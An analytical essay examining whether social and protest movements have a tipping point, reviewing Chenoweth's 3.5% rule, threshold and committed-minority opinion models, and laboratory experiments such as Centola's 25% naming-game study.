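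The chance that a leader would fall on a given day more than tripled between the lowest and highest levels of momentum, though it usually remained small. At or below the median of 28 events a week, no level of participation raised that chance. On this evidence, a single march in an otherwise quiet month would do little to remove a leader, even if it reached 3.5%.

Chenoweth and Belgioioso say they found a correlation and did not test for thresholds. The correlation lost significance in two of three models when they excluded riots. They list the military as the main agent of the leader's removal in 19 of the 24 cases and popular protest as the mechanism in only four, so many of these events look more like coups during unrest than victories for a movement. The turnout figures are also very rough because the source records crowds in broad bands. Crowds of 150,000 and 900,000 both enter the analysis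 as about 550,000, so in a country of 10 million, turnouts of 1.5% and 9% would be treated as the same.

### Lower success rates since 2010

Most of the campaigns behind the 3.5% figure took place when nonviolent movements were succeeding unusually often. Chenoweth reports that 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% have since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, with 8% succeeding in the 2010s. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth leads at Harvard's Ash Center, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. Its figure covers a narrower group of movements, which may partly explain the higher failure rate.

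One possible explanation is that governments have learned how to counter movements. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports that Chenoweth then thought regimes had become better at keeping elites loyal, infiltrating and dividing movements, and defending their own legitimacy. In the 2020 article, Chenoweth still thinks this may be part of the explanation but gives more weight to changes in the movements. Chenoweth argues that the claim that today's regimes are simply more entrenched relies too much on hindsight, because observers said the same of Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan until it fell. Chenoweth also doubts that America's retreat from promoting democracy explains much, given how many autocrats the United States had helped into power.

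Average peak participation in movements has fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Organisers now rely more on demonstrations and less on strikes and other noncooperation. Their reliance on social media makes them less able to plan, negotiate or keep going, and easier to surveil. Over half of nonviolent movements in the 2010s had a violent fringe, compared with about a third in earlier decades. *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023), a graduate student's paper, compares campaigns from 1945 to 1999 with those from 2000 to 2013 and finds that the later ones mobilised less well and used their leverage over opponents less effectively. Its data stop in 2013, so they cover only the beginning of the period with the lowest success rates.

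The fall in participation seems too small to explain the fall in the success rate. In the regressions that Dworschak reproduced, halving participation lowers the odds of success by roughly a quarter to a third. That would bring the success rate down from 65% in the 1990s to between 55% and 60%, not to 34%. The calculation is crude, since it uses averages and applies an estimate from older campaigns to new ones. But it suggests that movements that drew crowds as large as those of the 1990s would not automatically succeed as often.

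### The No Kings protests

The No Kings protests against the Trump administration are the closest the United States has come to 3.5% in recent years. Organisers claimed more than 5 million participants on 14 June 2025 (1.5% of a population of about 342 million), about 7 million on 18 October 2025 (2.0%) and about 8 million on 28 March 2026 (2.3%). The Crowd Counting Consortium, which Chenoweth co-directs, estimated the June turnout lower, at 2 to 4.8 million (0.6% to 1.4%). Each total adds up crowds in well over a thousand places, so an average error of a few hundred people per place would shift it by hundreds of thousands.

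Even by the organisers' count, the largest of these protest days drew about 4 million fewer people than the 12 million needed to reach 3.5%. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, so the shortfall alone is no reason to expect failure.

*No Kings draws crowds with focus on early voting* (Berger, 2026) reports that the No Kings coalition turned its 17 October 2026 day of action towards early voting in the midterm elections, and that thousands of people attended. NAVCO's definition of a campaign excludes electoral work, so any election result No Kings achieves won't be evidence for or against the 3.5% rule.

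## What mathematical models of tipping predict

The historical record contains too few large campaigns to show whether the success rate jumps at a particular size. Mathematical models can't settle this either, because the people in them are hypothetical, but they show what would have to be true of real people for a jump to happen.

### A crowd of 100

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each member of a crowd a threshold, the share of the crowd that the person must see join in before joining too. Thresholds differ because people differ in how much they want to act and how much they fear arrest. The actions of others matter because arrest becomes less likely as the crowd grows.

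Imagine 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

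If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a demented troublemaker among them, although the two crowds differ by only one person and have almost the same average threshold.

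We therefore can't tell from a headcount how many people it takes to start a cascade. It takes one person in the first crowd, two in the second, and would take 50 if everyone had a threshold of 50. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general condition. For everyone to join, more than *L* people must have a threshold of *L* or lower, for every whole number *L* from zero to one less than the size of the group. The cascade stops at the first *L* where this fails.

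Crowds with the same average threshold can also behave very differently. Granovetter modeled crowds of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. About six people rioted when it was just below 12.2, and nearly everyone did when it was just above. Granovetter found no obvious sociological explanation for the jump, which comes from the shape of the curve.

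Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose a large city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather at random. In 37% of crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so no riot starts. In another 14%, exactly one person has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1, so only that person riots. More than half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though the city's attitudes never change. Two countries with the same level of discontent could likewise have very different histories, which is another reason to be cautious about thresholds taken from a handful of historical cases.

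Macy and Evtushenko think that Granovetter's model makes people follow their thresholds too exactly. In it, someone with a threshold of 2 would never join a lone rioter. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this strict rule with a probability of joining that rises as the crowd approaches a person's threshold, and they also let people drop out again. With the smaller amount of randomness they tried, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has a 45% chance of joining at each step. Outcomes then became much more predictable, because one missing person no longer blocked everyone else. Randomness can also start a cascade in a group where everyone is keen but nobody is willing to go first. So the extreme fragility in Granovetter's example comes partly from the simplifying assumption of strict thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko still agree with his main point, that a crowd can get stuck at a level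 of participation that doesn't reflect what its members want.

Organisers can try to get round this by asking people to pledge to act if enough others do, and some AI campaign groups now collect such pledges.

### When people hide what they think

Predicting an outcome with Granovetter's model requires knowing everyone's threshold. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains why this is especially hard under a repressive government. People who dislike the government may support it in public because opposing it is dangerous, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of being insincere. As the opposition appears to grow, joining it becomes safer, so people who dislike the government a little less intensely become willing to oppose it openly.

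In one of Kuran's examples, nobody supports the opposition openly. Open support falls back to zero if people come to believe it is below 20%, and rises to 100% if they come to believe it is above 20%. Kuran then makes the population more discontented, and the tipping point drops from 20% to 15%. Open support is still zero, so an observer would see no change, even though a smaller shock could now bring down the government.

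Kuran's model weights people by their influence, so its percentages are not headcounts. A lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, so a small but influential group could carry out a revolution.

Iran is Kuran's main example. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left the country, the CIA judged in a study that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, leading the opposition from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. Afterwards the revolution seemed easy to explain, because people who had concealed their grievances now talked about them freely. Kuran argues that historians who rely on those grievances overestimate what anyone could have known beforehand.

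This explanation depends on people hiding their views out of fear, so it is weaker where they can speak freely. Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, and in a democracy, anonymous polls and actual secret ballots give a fair idea of these preferences. When a majority tells pollsters that it wants AI regulated, a protest has less hidden opinion to reveal. People may still misjudge how many others would act on that opinion, and pollsters rarely ask them about this.

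### The model behind 10%

The models above describe people deciding whether to act, but the 10% figure comes from a model of people deciding which opinion to hold. In that model, by Xie and colleagues, everyone starts with an old opinion except a committed minority that holds a new one. An uncommitted person can hold the old opinion, the new one, or both.

The population changes through a long series of two-person exchanges:

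1. The computer picks a speaker at random, and then a listener from among the speaker's contacts.
2. The speaker voices an opinion. A speaker who holds both picks one at random.
3. If the listener already holds that opinion, even alongside the other, both people keep it and drop the other one.
4. If the listener doesn't hold it, the listener adds it and now holds both.

Committed people never change, but they aren't more persuasive than other people and don't speak more often.

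Suppose that everyone can meet everyone and that the population is very large. Let *p* be the committed share of the population, *a* the share of uncommitted people who hold only the new opinion, *b* the share who hold only the old one, and *m* the share who hold both. The four shares add up to 1, and they change at these rates:

d*a*/d*t* = −*ab* + *m*² + *ma* + (3/2)*pm*

d*b*/d*t* = −*ab* + *m*² + *mb* − *pb*

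Each term corresponds to a kind of meeting. When people with opposite opinions meet, the listener ends up holding both, so each side loses people at the rate *ab*. When two people who hold both opinions meet, both keep only the one the speaker voices, which adds *m*² to each side. The terms *ma* and *mb* are the net gains from meetings between people who hold both opinions and people who hold one. The terms with *p* represent meetings with the committed minority, who turn holders of the old opinion into holders of both, and holders of both into holders of the new one.

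The old majority survives if the population can come to rest with most people still holding the old opinion. Xie and colleagues look for such resting points by setting both rates to zero. Writing *z* for the share who hold the old opinion at all, alone or alongside the new one, the two equations reduce to one:

*z*³ − (2 − *p*/2)*z* + 1 + *p*/2 = 0

When *p* is small, this equation has two solutions between 0 and 1. The higher one is a stable state in which the old opinion dominates. If the old opinion's share falls below the lower one, the new opinion takes over. As the committed minority grows, the two solutions move closer together until they meet when *p* is 9.789%. Above that, neither solution exists, so the old opinion can no longer hold a stable majority.

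Solving the equations for a few values of *p* shows where the population ends up.

| Committed to the new opinion | Others who hold only the new opinion | Hold both | Hold only the old opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 88.6% |
| 9% | 4.9% | 12.0% | 74.1% |
| 9.79% (the threshold) | 9.6% | 15.6% | 65.0% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The threshold is close to 10% because the committed minority keeps making people unsure, meaning that they hold both opinions, while the majority keeps persuading them back. When the minority is 5% of the population, the majority opinion easily prevails. At 9%, there are enough unsure people and converts to influence one another, which helps the minority. Just below the threshold, about 19% of the population already hold only the new opinion and another 16% hold both.

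Below the threshold, the minority still wins eventually through a lucky run of exchanges, but this takes far longer in a larger population. A round is the time it takes for each person to speak once on average. If 1,000 people would need 1,000 rounds, 2,000 people would need about a million. Above the threshold, doubling the population adds only a fixed number of rounds.

Xie and colleagues also simulated networks in which each person has only a few contacts. They found the same pattern, but the change happened at a slightly smaller share of committed people.

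### What moves the number

Researchers have since changed the rules of this model in many ways, some of which hardly move the threshold. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, added two adjustable parameters and still found a critical size for the committed minority, above which it takes over quickly and below which it takes over very slowly. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), only the listener changes after an exchange, and the threshold falls from about 10% to about 7%.

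Other changes to the models affect the threshold more. A review of such models, *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), reports thresholds between 10% and 40% when people differ in how strongly they are committed. According to *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015), the more opinions the uncommitted people are divided among, the smaller the minority that can win them over.

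*Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) reports the lowest figure. In its model, people talk in groups as well as in pairs and are reluctant to settle on one opinion. Even when everyone in a group already knows the opinion the speaker voices, they drop the alternative only with probability β, which is 1 in the original model. The researchers ran their version on wearable-sensor records of who had met whom at a French high school. When β was 0.336, a single committed person among 327 (0.3% of the population) converted everyone in about 95% of runs, but when β was 1, a single person failed to convert the population.

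Reluctance helps a minority in this model because the majority survives by getting people to forget the new opinion. In the version with pairs only, a person who holds both opinions and is surrounded by people who hold the old one drops the new opinion at a rate of 1.5β per round and passes it on at a rate of 0.5. When β is 1, forgetting is three times as fast as spreading. When β is one third, the two rates are equal and forgetting no longer protects the majority. The 0.3% result comes from a population with β at 0.336, where forgetting is only slightly faster than spreading. If β is lower still, the committed minority doesn't win outright. In runs with 3% committed and β at 0.28, both opinions survived.

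Very small and very large groups favoured the minority more than medium-sized ones did, so a minority would not always gain from holding bigger meetings.

Memory changes the number even more clearly. Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, study a model in which each person remembers the last *M* opinions they heard and voices whichever is more common among them. If *C* is the committed share and *r* is the share of the time that people hear the new opinion, the population is at rest when

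*r* = *C* + (1 − *C*)Φ(*r*)

Here Φ(*r*) is the probability that an uncommitted person voices the new opinion, which is the chance that it makes up more than half of that person's memories, with ties counting as half. With a memory of one, Φ(*r*) is simply *r*, and the only solution for any committed minority is *r* = 1. Everyone eventually adopts the new opinion, so there is no threshold. A minority of 1% would convert half of the others in about 70 rounds. Working out the formula for longer memories gives these thresholds:

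| Opinions each person remembers | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Any share above zero |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 70 | 37% |

As the memory gets longer, the threshold approaches 50%. A few unusual conversations hardly sway someone with a long memory, so the committed minority has to supply nearly half of what that person hears. The threshold for a memory of 12 is close to the 25% that Centola's team reported from the laboratory, but other memory lengths give different thresholds. Nobody knows how many conversations people draw on when they make up their minds about AI.

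*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) models a committed minority that also moves around. Ordinary people sit at fixed places in a network and copy what they have recently seen most often among their neighbours. Committed people sometimes swap places with a neighbour, which brings them into contact with new people. In many of the set-ups the researchers tried, the minority always won if the simulation ran for long enough. They therefore measured how long a complete takeover took, and found that movement sped it up more than anything else.

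Time also affects the thresholds in this study. Shymanski and colleagues define the threshold as the committed share at which half the population has adopted the new behaviour by the end of a run. If the minority would win eventually anyway, a shorter run gives a higher threshold, so the model would give a higher threshold for a campaign with a deadline than for one that can wait for decades.

### When the other side is committed too

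None of these minorities faces committed opponents, an advantage that political campaigns rarely have. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, added a second committed group that never gives up the old opinion.

In one example, 200 people have about six contacts each, and 10% of the people are committed to the old opinion. When another 10% are committed to the new one, they convert only about 5% of the population, even after 2,500 steps. When 12.5% are committed to the new one, they win over most of the uncommitted people within 250 steps. In a large population without committed opponents, 10% would have been enough.

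A committed minority must be larger to tip the population when the opposing group is larger, but it needs a smaller lead over that group. With no committed opponents, it needs a lead of nearly 10 percentage points. If everyone can meet everyone, the required lead falls to zero when the opposing group reaches 16.23% (√10 − 3) of the population. If either group is larger than that, there is no tipping point, and the minority's influence grows gradually with its size.

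Even in the model that produced the 10% figure, a campaign can't know whether 10% is enough without also counting its committed opponents. For an AI pause, those would include people whose careers and savings depend on continued development. If both sides are large, the model doesn't predict a sudden breakthrough, though it does support continued recruiting.

### An average of 25%

Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, reviewed models and empirical studies. The average tipping point was 24% of the population in the models and 27% in the empirical studies, and individual results ranged from 10% to 43%. Everall and colleagues write that most cases tip at or below 40%, but that tipping is not guaranteed.

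The agreement between 24% and 27% is less impressive than it looks, because Everall and colleagues averaged only cases in which a minority grew into a majority. The averages therefore don't show how often a minority of 25% fails to become one.

They also place the tipping point where adoption is accelerating fastest, and count everyone who has adopted the new behaviour by then. That count includes people the committed minority has already converted, so it is not the size of the minority itself. Many things that spread gradually follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. On the standard version, the logistic curve, acceleration always peaks when 21% of the eventual adopters have joined, whether or not the group had a critical mass. If many of the reviewed cases roughly followed this curve, an average in the twenties would be unsurprising even without a real threshold.

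The review covers norms, values and behaviours that pass from person to person, and it leaves out changes in legislation, so a campaigner who wants a new law can't take a 25% target from it. Everall and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone will use such methods to calculate tipping points across different systems.

Part of the difficulty is the term itself. Manjana Milkoreit, who studies how researchers use the idea, warned in 2023 against applying "tipping point" too widely. According to Everall and colleagues, Milkoreit found that the term's meaning changes slightly as researchers carry it from one field to another. Researchers agree more on the features of a tipping process: the change is abrupt, feeds on itself and is hard to reverse, and the system has more than one stable state. A petition that gains signatures quickly after a television programme meets the first condition,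 but it hasn't tipped unless each signature makes the next one more likely.

### From a model to a real society

The models show that a small committed minority can overturn a majority without money, authority or unusual powers of persuasion, as long as people influence one another in the way the models assume. Change may therefore be possible even when the majority is stable, and a campaign may be working even after years without visible progress.

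These models can't supply the critical-mass threshold for a real society, because it depends on quantities that nobody has measured there. In *Tipping to Climate Action*, which connects the memory model to a simple climate model, Wyse, Foxall and Tyson chose most of the settings so that opinion tips in about half of the runs, and they describe their results as qualitative. This is a reasonable way to study what would follow from tipping, but it assumes how often opinion tips, which is what a campaigner wants to know. Shymanski and colleagues likewise say that their model does not predict the behaviour of any particular society.

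Xie and colleagues suggest a historical parallel, noting that the American civil-rights movement began to rise shortly after the African-American share of the population passed 10%. The comparison doesn't work. Belonging to a group is not the same as being committed to an opinion, and the African-American share was about 19% in 1790 and didn't fall below 10% until around 1920. If 10% had been enough, the change should have come well over a century earlier.

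These models also differ from real campaigns. Xie and colleagues say their original model suits situations in which people lose little by changing their minds. In their study of rival groups, they point out that opinions in the model spread only through conversations between contacts, not through media, public demonstrations or door-to-door campaigning. The model therefore can't show whether a march would bring a population closer to 10%.

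To calculate a threshold for a real country, researchers would need to know how people respond when they hear a minority view, how much of their past experience they take into account, whom they talk to, and how many committed people are on each side. Laboratory experiments can set some of these in advance and measure others, but only for small groups and simple choices.

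## What experiments on committed minorities found

### Ten groups and one face

Centola and colleagues ran the experiment behind the 25% figure between July and October 2015. Each group had 20 to 30 members. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed them a picture of a face, and each partner typed a name for it. If the names matched, both partners gained 10 cents. Otherwise both lost 10 cents, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Participants then saw what their partner had typed and repeated the task with the same picture and another randomly chosen partner. The researchers didn't tell participants how large the group was and paid nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

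Every group still settled on one name. The researchers treated a name as established once all but at most two of the ordinary participants were using it. In three of the five trials, the planted participants typed nothing until then. In the other two, they helped establish the first name to save time. After that, the planted participants all typed the same new name until the end. The researchers picked new names, such as "Mary", that had often won in earlier experiments, so that they would be about as acceptable as the old ones.

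Each trial used two groups of the same size, one with a minority below 25% and one with a minority of 25% or more. The five smaller minorities, the largest of which was 21%, all failed. On average, only 6% of the other members of their groups were using the new name in the final round. All five larger minorities persuaded most of the other members to switch. With a minority of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others were using the new name by the end, and with a minority of 31%, all of them were.

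When only a quarter of the group uses a new name, someone who keeps the old one matches three partners in four and gains an average of 5 cents a round, while someone who switches loses 5 cents. According to the researchers, the new name can still spread because people go by the names they have heard recently, as in the memory model of the previous section, here with a memory of 12.

If a fifth of the group always types the new name, it will be the more common one in a given person's memory only about 1% of the time, counting half of the ties. The few people who switch to it soon see the old name again and switch back. If a quarter of the group always types the new name, the figure is about 3%. At that rate, enough people switch to noticeably change what others see, so more people switch, until the new name replaces the old one.

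### How precise the 25% is

Each planted participant accounts for 5 percentage points of a group of 20 and 3.3 points of a group of 30. In a group of 24, five planted participants make up 21% and six make up 25%, with no possible share in between. The results therefore fit a threshold of 22% as well as one of 25%. Still, the experiment had failures just below the threshold and successes just above it, which narrows the range much more than the historical data do for protest.

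There were also only ten groups. If five of them were going to change their name whatever the size of the minority, the chance that these would be exactly the five with the larger minorities is 1 in 252, so we can be fairly confident that size mattered. We can be much less confident that a minority of 25% nearly always wins, because five wins out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, by the same reasoning as for the ten campaigns above 3.5%.

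The best evidence for a tipping point is that in every group, either very few people switched or nearly three quarters or more did. If each planted participant had persuaded a few others, a slightly larger minority would have produced only slightly more converts.

The experiment showed a clearer threshold than the model predicts for groups this small. In simulations with 24 people and about 45 rounds (the experiment's average length), minorities between 20% and 30% sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The model produces a sharp threshold, at 24.2%, only with at least 1,000 people and about 1,000 rounds.

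Centola and colleagues estimated the memory length of 12 from an earlier experiment on the same website, so the 25% threshold was a real prediction and is more convincing than one fitted to the results afterwards. But the prediction depends heavily on that estimate, because a longer memory raises the model's threshold. Participants' individual choices give only a lower limit for memory length, because the model predicted about 80% of them correctly for any length above ten. The upper limit of about 13 is based on the success of 25% minorities, so it isn't independent support for the 25% figure.

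The threshold also depends on which convention people prefer. In the supplement to their paper, the researchers find that a minority of less than 10% is enough when people value the new convention twice as much as the old one. They write in the paper that when people are biased towards the old convention, the minority needs to be only marginally larger. That may be true of a slight bias, but not of a strong one. Someone who remembers the last 12 interactions and values the old convention twice as much will adopt the new one only if it was used in more than eight of them. Solving the model for that case gives a threshold of about 43%.

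In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had copies of a language model play a naming game with one another. Once a group had agreed on one of two letters, Q or M, they added committed copies that always answered with the other letter. All four models they tested were released in 2024 or earlier. With Llama 3, one committed copy out of 48 (2%) was enough to replace Q with M, but replacing M with Q took six (12.5%). Groups of 24 copies of Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed copies, but it took ten (42%) to make a group give up M. With Llama 2 it took 16 out of 24 (67%), a majority. Most of the models showed no clear preference for either letter at the start of the game and developed one only as the copies interacted. These results are weak evidence about people, who may not share the models' habits, but they show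 that the critical share can vary widely in the same game when the players favour one option, even if the options look equally good to an outsider.

### What the naming game leaves out

Participants in the naming game had no stake in which name won. Nobody organised to defend the old name. Each person saw immediately what a partner had chosen, whereas it can take years to learn that colleagues or neighbours have changed their minds. Once enough people had switched, the change was complete, because it didn't need anyone's approval. The researchers also supplied the committed minority, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have volunteered for it.

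Later experiments gave people a stake in the outcome, and one of them waited to see whether a minority would form by itself.

### Groups that keep a norm nobody wants

For *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler recruited 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, and divided them into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, the computer paired the students at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Then, one by one and at random times, the students began to earn more from green, until all of them would have been better off had the group switched.

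When two students chose different colours, each incurred a penalty that grew with the number of people in the group who had chosen the other colour. The first person to choose green therefore faced the largest penalty. Everyone knew how fast preferences were changing, so nobody could stick with blue because they mistakenly believed the others still preferred it. Kuran's explanation of why unpopular governments survive, that people hide what they want, doesn't apply here.

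The researchers calculated a threshold from the payoffs. If *b* is the extra reward for choosing the colour you prefer and *p* is the largest possible penalty, green becomes the better choice once the share of the group choosing it reaches

0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*

If *b* is 14% of *p*, for example, the threshold is 43%. This threshold counts everyone who has already switched, whereas Centola's 25% counts only the people who never waver. In the naming game neither name paid more, so *b* was zero and the threshold in Andreoni's sense was 50%. A committed minority of 25% was enough because it gradually won over others until the total reached 50%.

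There were nine versions of the experiment, with six groups in each.

| What the researchers changed | Payoff threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for choosing green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| A poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
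| Public information on preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| A bonus for the four earliest adopters of the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others had chosen | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the baseline, all six groups stayed with blue even when every member preferred green and knew that the others did too, so unanimous support for a change is evidently not always enough to bring it about.

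In Andreoni and colleagues' model, the chance of switching falls quickly from near certainty to zero once the threshold passes about 35%, because somebody has to go first. People in the model differ in how much they think they can speed up the change by acting now. With the values the researchers estimated from the data, about 55% of those who prefer green would choose it before anyone else when the threshold is 30%, but only about 1% would when it is 43%. At 1%, about four in five groups of 20 would contain nobody willing to start.

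The students who set their own penalties made things worse by raising them over time, apparently to avoid the losses of a messy transition. Those who had just lost money through a mismatch were especially likely to raise them.

The poll helped more than any other change that kept the payoffs the same. It took place in round 14, when a clear majority could be expected to prefer green. It can't have told the students much they didn't know, but it gave them all a point at which to expect the others to switch. Faster feedback helped much less, and in most groups it led to fewer attempts to start a change, probably because students saw sooner that everyone else was still choosing blue. With six groups per version, only the larger differences are reliable. A gap as large as the one between the poll and the baseline would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but a result of three groups out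 of six would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

Most people who moved early lost money by doing so. Even where the group did switch, the large majority of early movers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. In separate tests, they tended to be more willing to take risks and less inclined to conform. The bonus for early adopters produced a group of first movers every time, but in half the groups the rest didn't follow. Andreoni and colleagues think such rewards don't motivate slightly less eager people, who must also switch for a change to succeed.

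### When the new option belongs to the other party

In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues tested what happens when the options carry a political meaning. They ran the experiment online around the 2020 US presidential election and analysed 68 groups with 805 participants. Each group began with 12 people, either all Democrats or all Republicans, but participants were not told this. In each round, two partners earned 200 points each if they chose the same option and 50 points each if they didn't.

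Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payoffs for about half its members, chosen at random. These members earned 350 points whenever they chose the other option, whatever their partner did. The researchers then observed whether the remaining members, who kept the old payoffs, would also switch.

Some groups chose between the symbols @ and #, and others between a picture of a triumphant Joe Biden and one of a triumphant Donald Trump. The pictures did not affect anyone's pay. Every Democratic group that saw the pictures settled on Biden and every Republican group on Trump, so the new option in these groups was always the picture of the other side's triumphant candidate.

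| Share choosing the new option in the last round | Symbols | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Members paid more to switch | 94% | 66% |
| Members with unchanged payoffs | 76% | 22% |

To measure how far the change had spread by itself, the researchers took the share of the group that ended up with the new option, subtracted the share they had paid to switch, and divided by the share they hadn't paid. If fewer people switched than had been paid to, they divided by the paid share instead. A score of 1 means everyone switched, and 0 means the change went no further than the payments. The groups with symbols averaged 0.69. The groups with pictures averaged −0.13, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

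About a third of the members whom the researchers paid to choose the rival's picture refused, although refusing cost them at least $1.50 for each round that counted towards their pay. Their refusal helped keep the new option to about 44% of the whole group on average, so a member with unchanged payoffs was still slightly more likely to match a partner by staying with the old one. Some of those who didn't switch may have cared little about the pictures and stayed only because they noticed that the change had stalled.

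This was a hard test because Ehret and colleagues recruited almost exclusively people who felt warmly about one candidate and coldly about the other, and ran the experiment during an election and its aftermath. Within the groups that saw the pictures, the people who felt most strongly against the other side were the least likely to switch. A milder political association would probably discourage switching less. Even so, about half of each group had a financial reason to change, twice the share that had sufficed in the naming game, and most of the rest did not switch. There were also no opponents present, since everyone in a group belonged to the same party.

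### Whom to persuade first

Most campaigns start with people who already partly agree. In *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr used a mathematical model to examine whether this is wise. Their main example is female genital cutting, which many families practice partly because they worry that their daughters couldn't otherwise marry. As in Granovetter's model, each family has its own threshold for how many others must abandon the practice before it does too.

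In an invented example, ten families will each abandon the practice once 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9 other families, respectively, have done so. No family will go first, so nothing changes. A programme then persuades three of them to stop whatever the others do.

- If it picks the three most willing families (1, 2 and 3), the next family needs to see five others and sees only three. The change stops at three families.
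- If it picks the three most resistant (8, 9 and 9), the three most willing follow immediately, which makes six. The next three then follow, and then the last one, so all ten abandon the practice.
- If it picks a spread (2, 5 and 8), eight of the ten end up abandoning it.

A programme that starts with the most willing people works on those whom social influence would have won over anyway, and leaves the most resistant to be persuaded by others. Efferson and colleagues note that campaigns against female genital cutting have traditionally worked with the most receptive communities.

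Targeting resistant people is difficult because they are hard to persuade. In a field experiment in 122 communities in Sudan, those who most favoured cutting were the least likely to respond. When the researchers added this to the model, targeting the resistant lost much of its advantage. When they also assumed that people mostly mix with others who think like them, a random sample usually worked better than either extreme, because it put a few converts into every part of the population. But whom the programme targeted mattered much less than how willing the population was initially. If most families were resistant, the change hardly spread beyond those directly persuaded, and if most were amenable, it spread widely whatever the programme did.

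Group identity reduced the spread further. In one version of the model, people in two groups sometimes chose whatever was unpopular in the other group. The groups could then settle on opposite customs, with one keeping the practice to set itself apart. The researchers cite the Meru district of Kenya, where a council of local leaders banned cutting in 1956. Many people saw these leaders as tools of the colonial government. Over the next three years thousands of people defied the ban, and some girls cut one another with razor blades.

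This is a model, so it shows what follows from its assumptions, not how often they hold. An online experiment with 1,400 participants, which the University of Lausanne describes in a seminar announcement, supports the central point. The researchers varied which people they targeted and how many, and found that the initial variation in participants' preferences significantly affected how far the change spread. Another threshold model, in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), predicts that the same intervention can tip one population, have little effect on a second and cause a backlash in a third, depending on people's preferences and how burdensome the new behaviour is for them.

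The advice to start with a random sample has a further limit for campaigns, because the model assumes an outside organisation that can choose whom to approach and already has the staff to do it. A new movement has to find its staff and volunteers among people who already agree with it. The advice fits a later stage better, when a group has recruited most of the enthusiasts and must decide whether to hold another event for them or go where few people have heard of it.

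### How far the results carry

Centola and colleagues think their findings apply best inside organisations, where membership is clear and people gain from acting as their colleagues do. They point out that 25% is close to the 30% that observers had proposed for women in corporate leadership. Extending the findings to organisations is reasonable for some habits, such as how people address one another or whether they interrupt in meetings. It is less convincing for the promotion of women, because some people have a stake in keeping the existing arrangement and a board can refuse to change it.

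The size of real societies is probably a smaller problem than it seems. In the simulations, the threshold hardly changed between populations of 20 and 100,000, and it fell slightly, though not below 20%, when each person met only a few others. No experiment has confirmed this in large populations, but there is no obvious reason why changing a convention should take a larger committed share of them, provided that people still gain by matching those around them.

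The researchers also expect the results to apply online, such as to standards of civility on Facebook or bullying in teenagers' chat groups. They cite the 50 Cent Party, whose members the Chinese government reportedly rewards for posting on social media as if they were ordinary users. If a quarter of a forum can change its customs, an organisation with enough money can hire that quarter, and so can its opponents. Each of the ten groups in the naming game had only one committed minority. In the two-opinion model of the previous section, a second, opposing minority raises the number of committed people needed and can remove the tipping point, but none of these experiments tested that.

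Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, a summary of the experiment for general readers, links it to research on activism, citing the legalisation of marijuana and the acceptance of same-sex marriage. Both examples involve a change in social norms and a change in law. People feel free to smoke marijuana at a party, or to bring a same-sex partner, depending on how the other guests are likely to react. These norms could tip, because the situation is close to the one in the experiments. But legislators, judges or voters decide whether marijuana is legal, and in a referendum a committed 25% loses if everyone else votes the other way.

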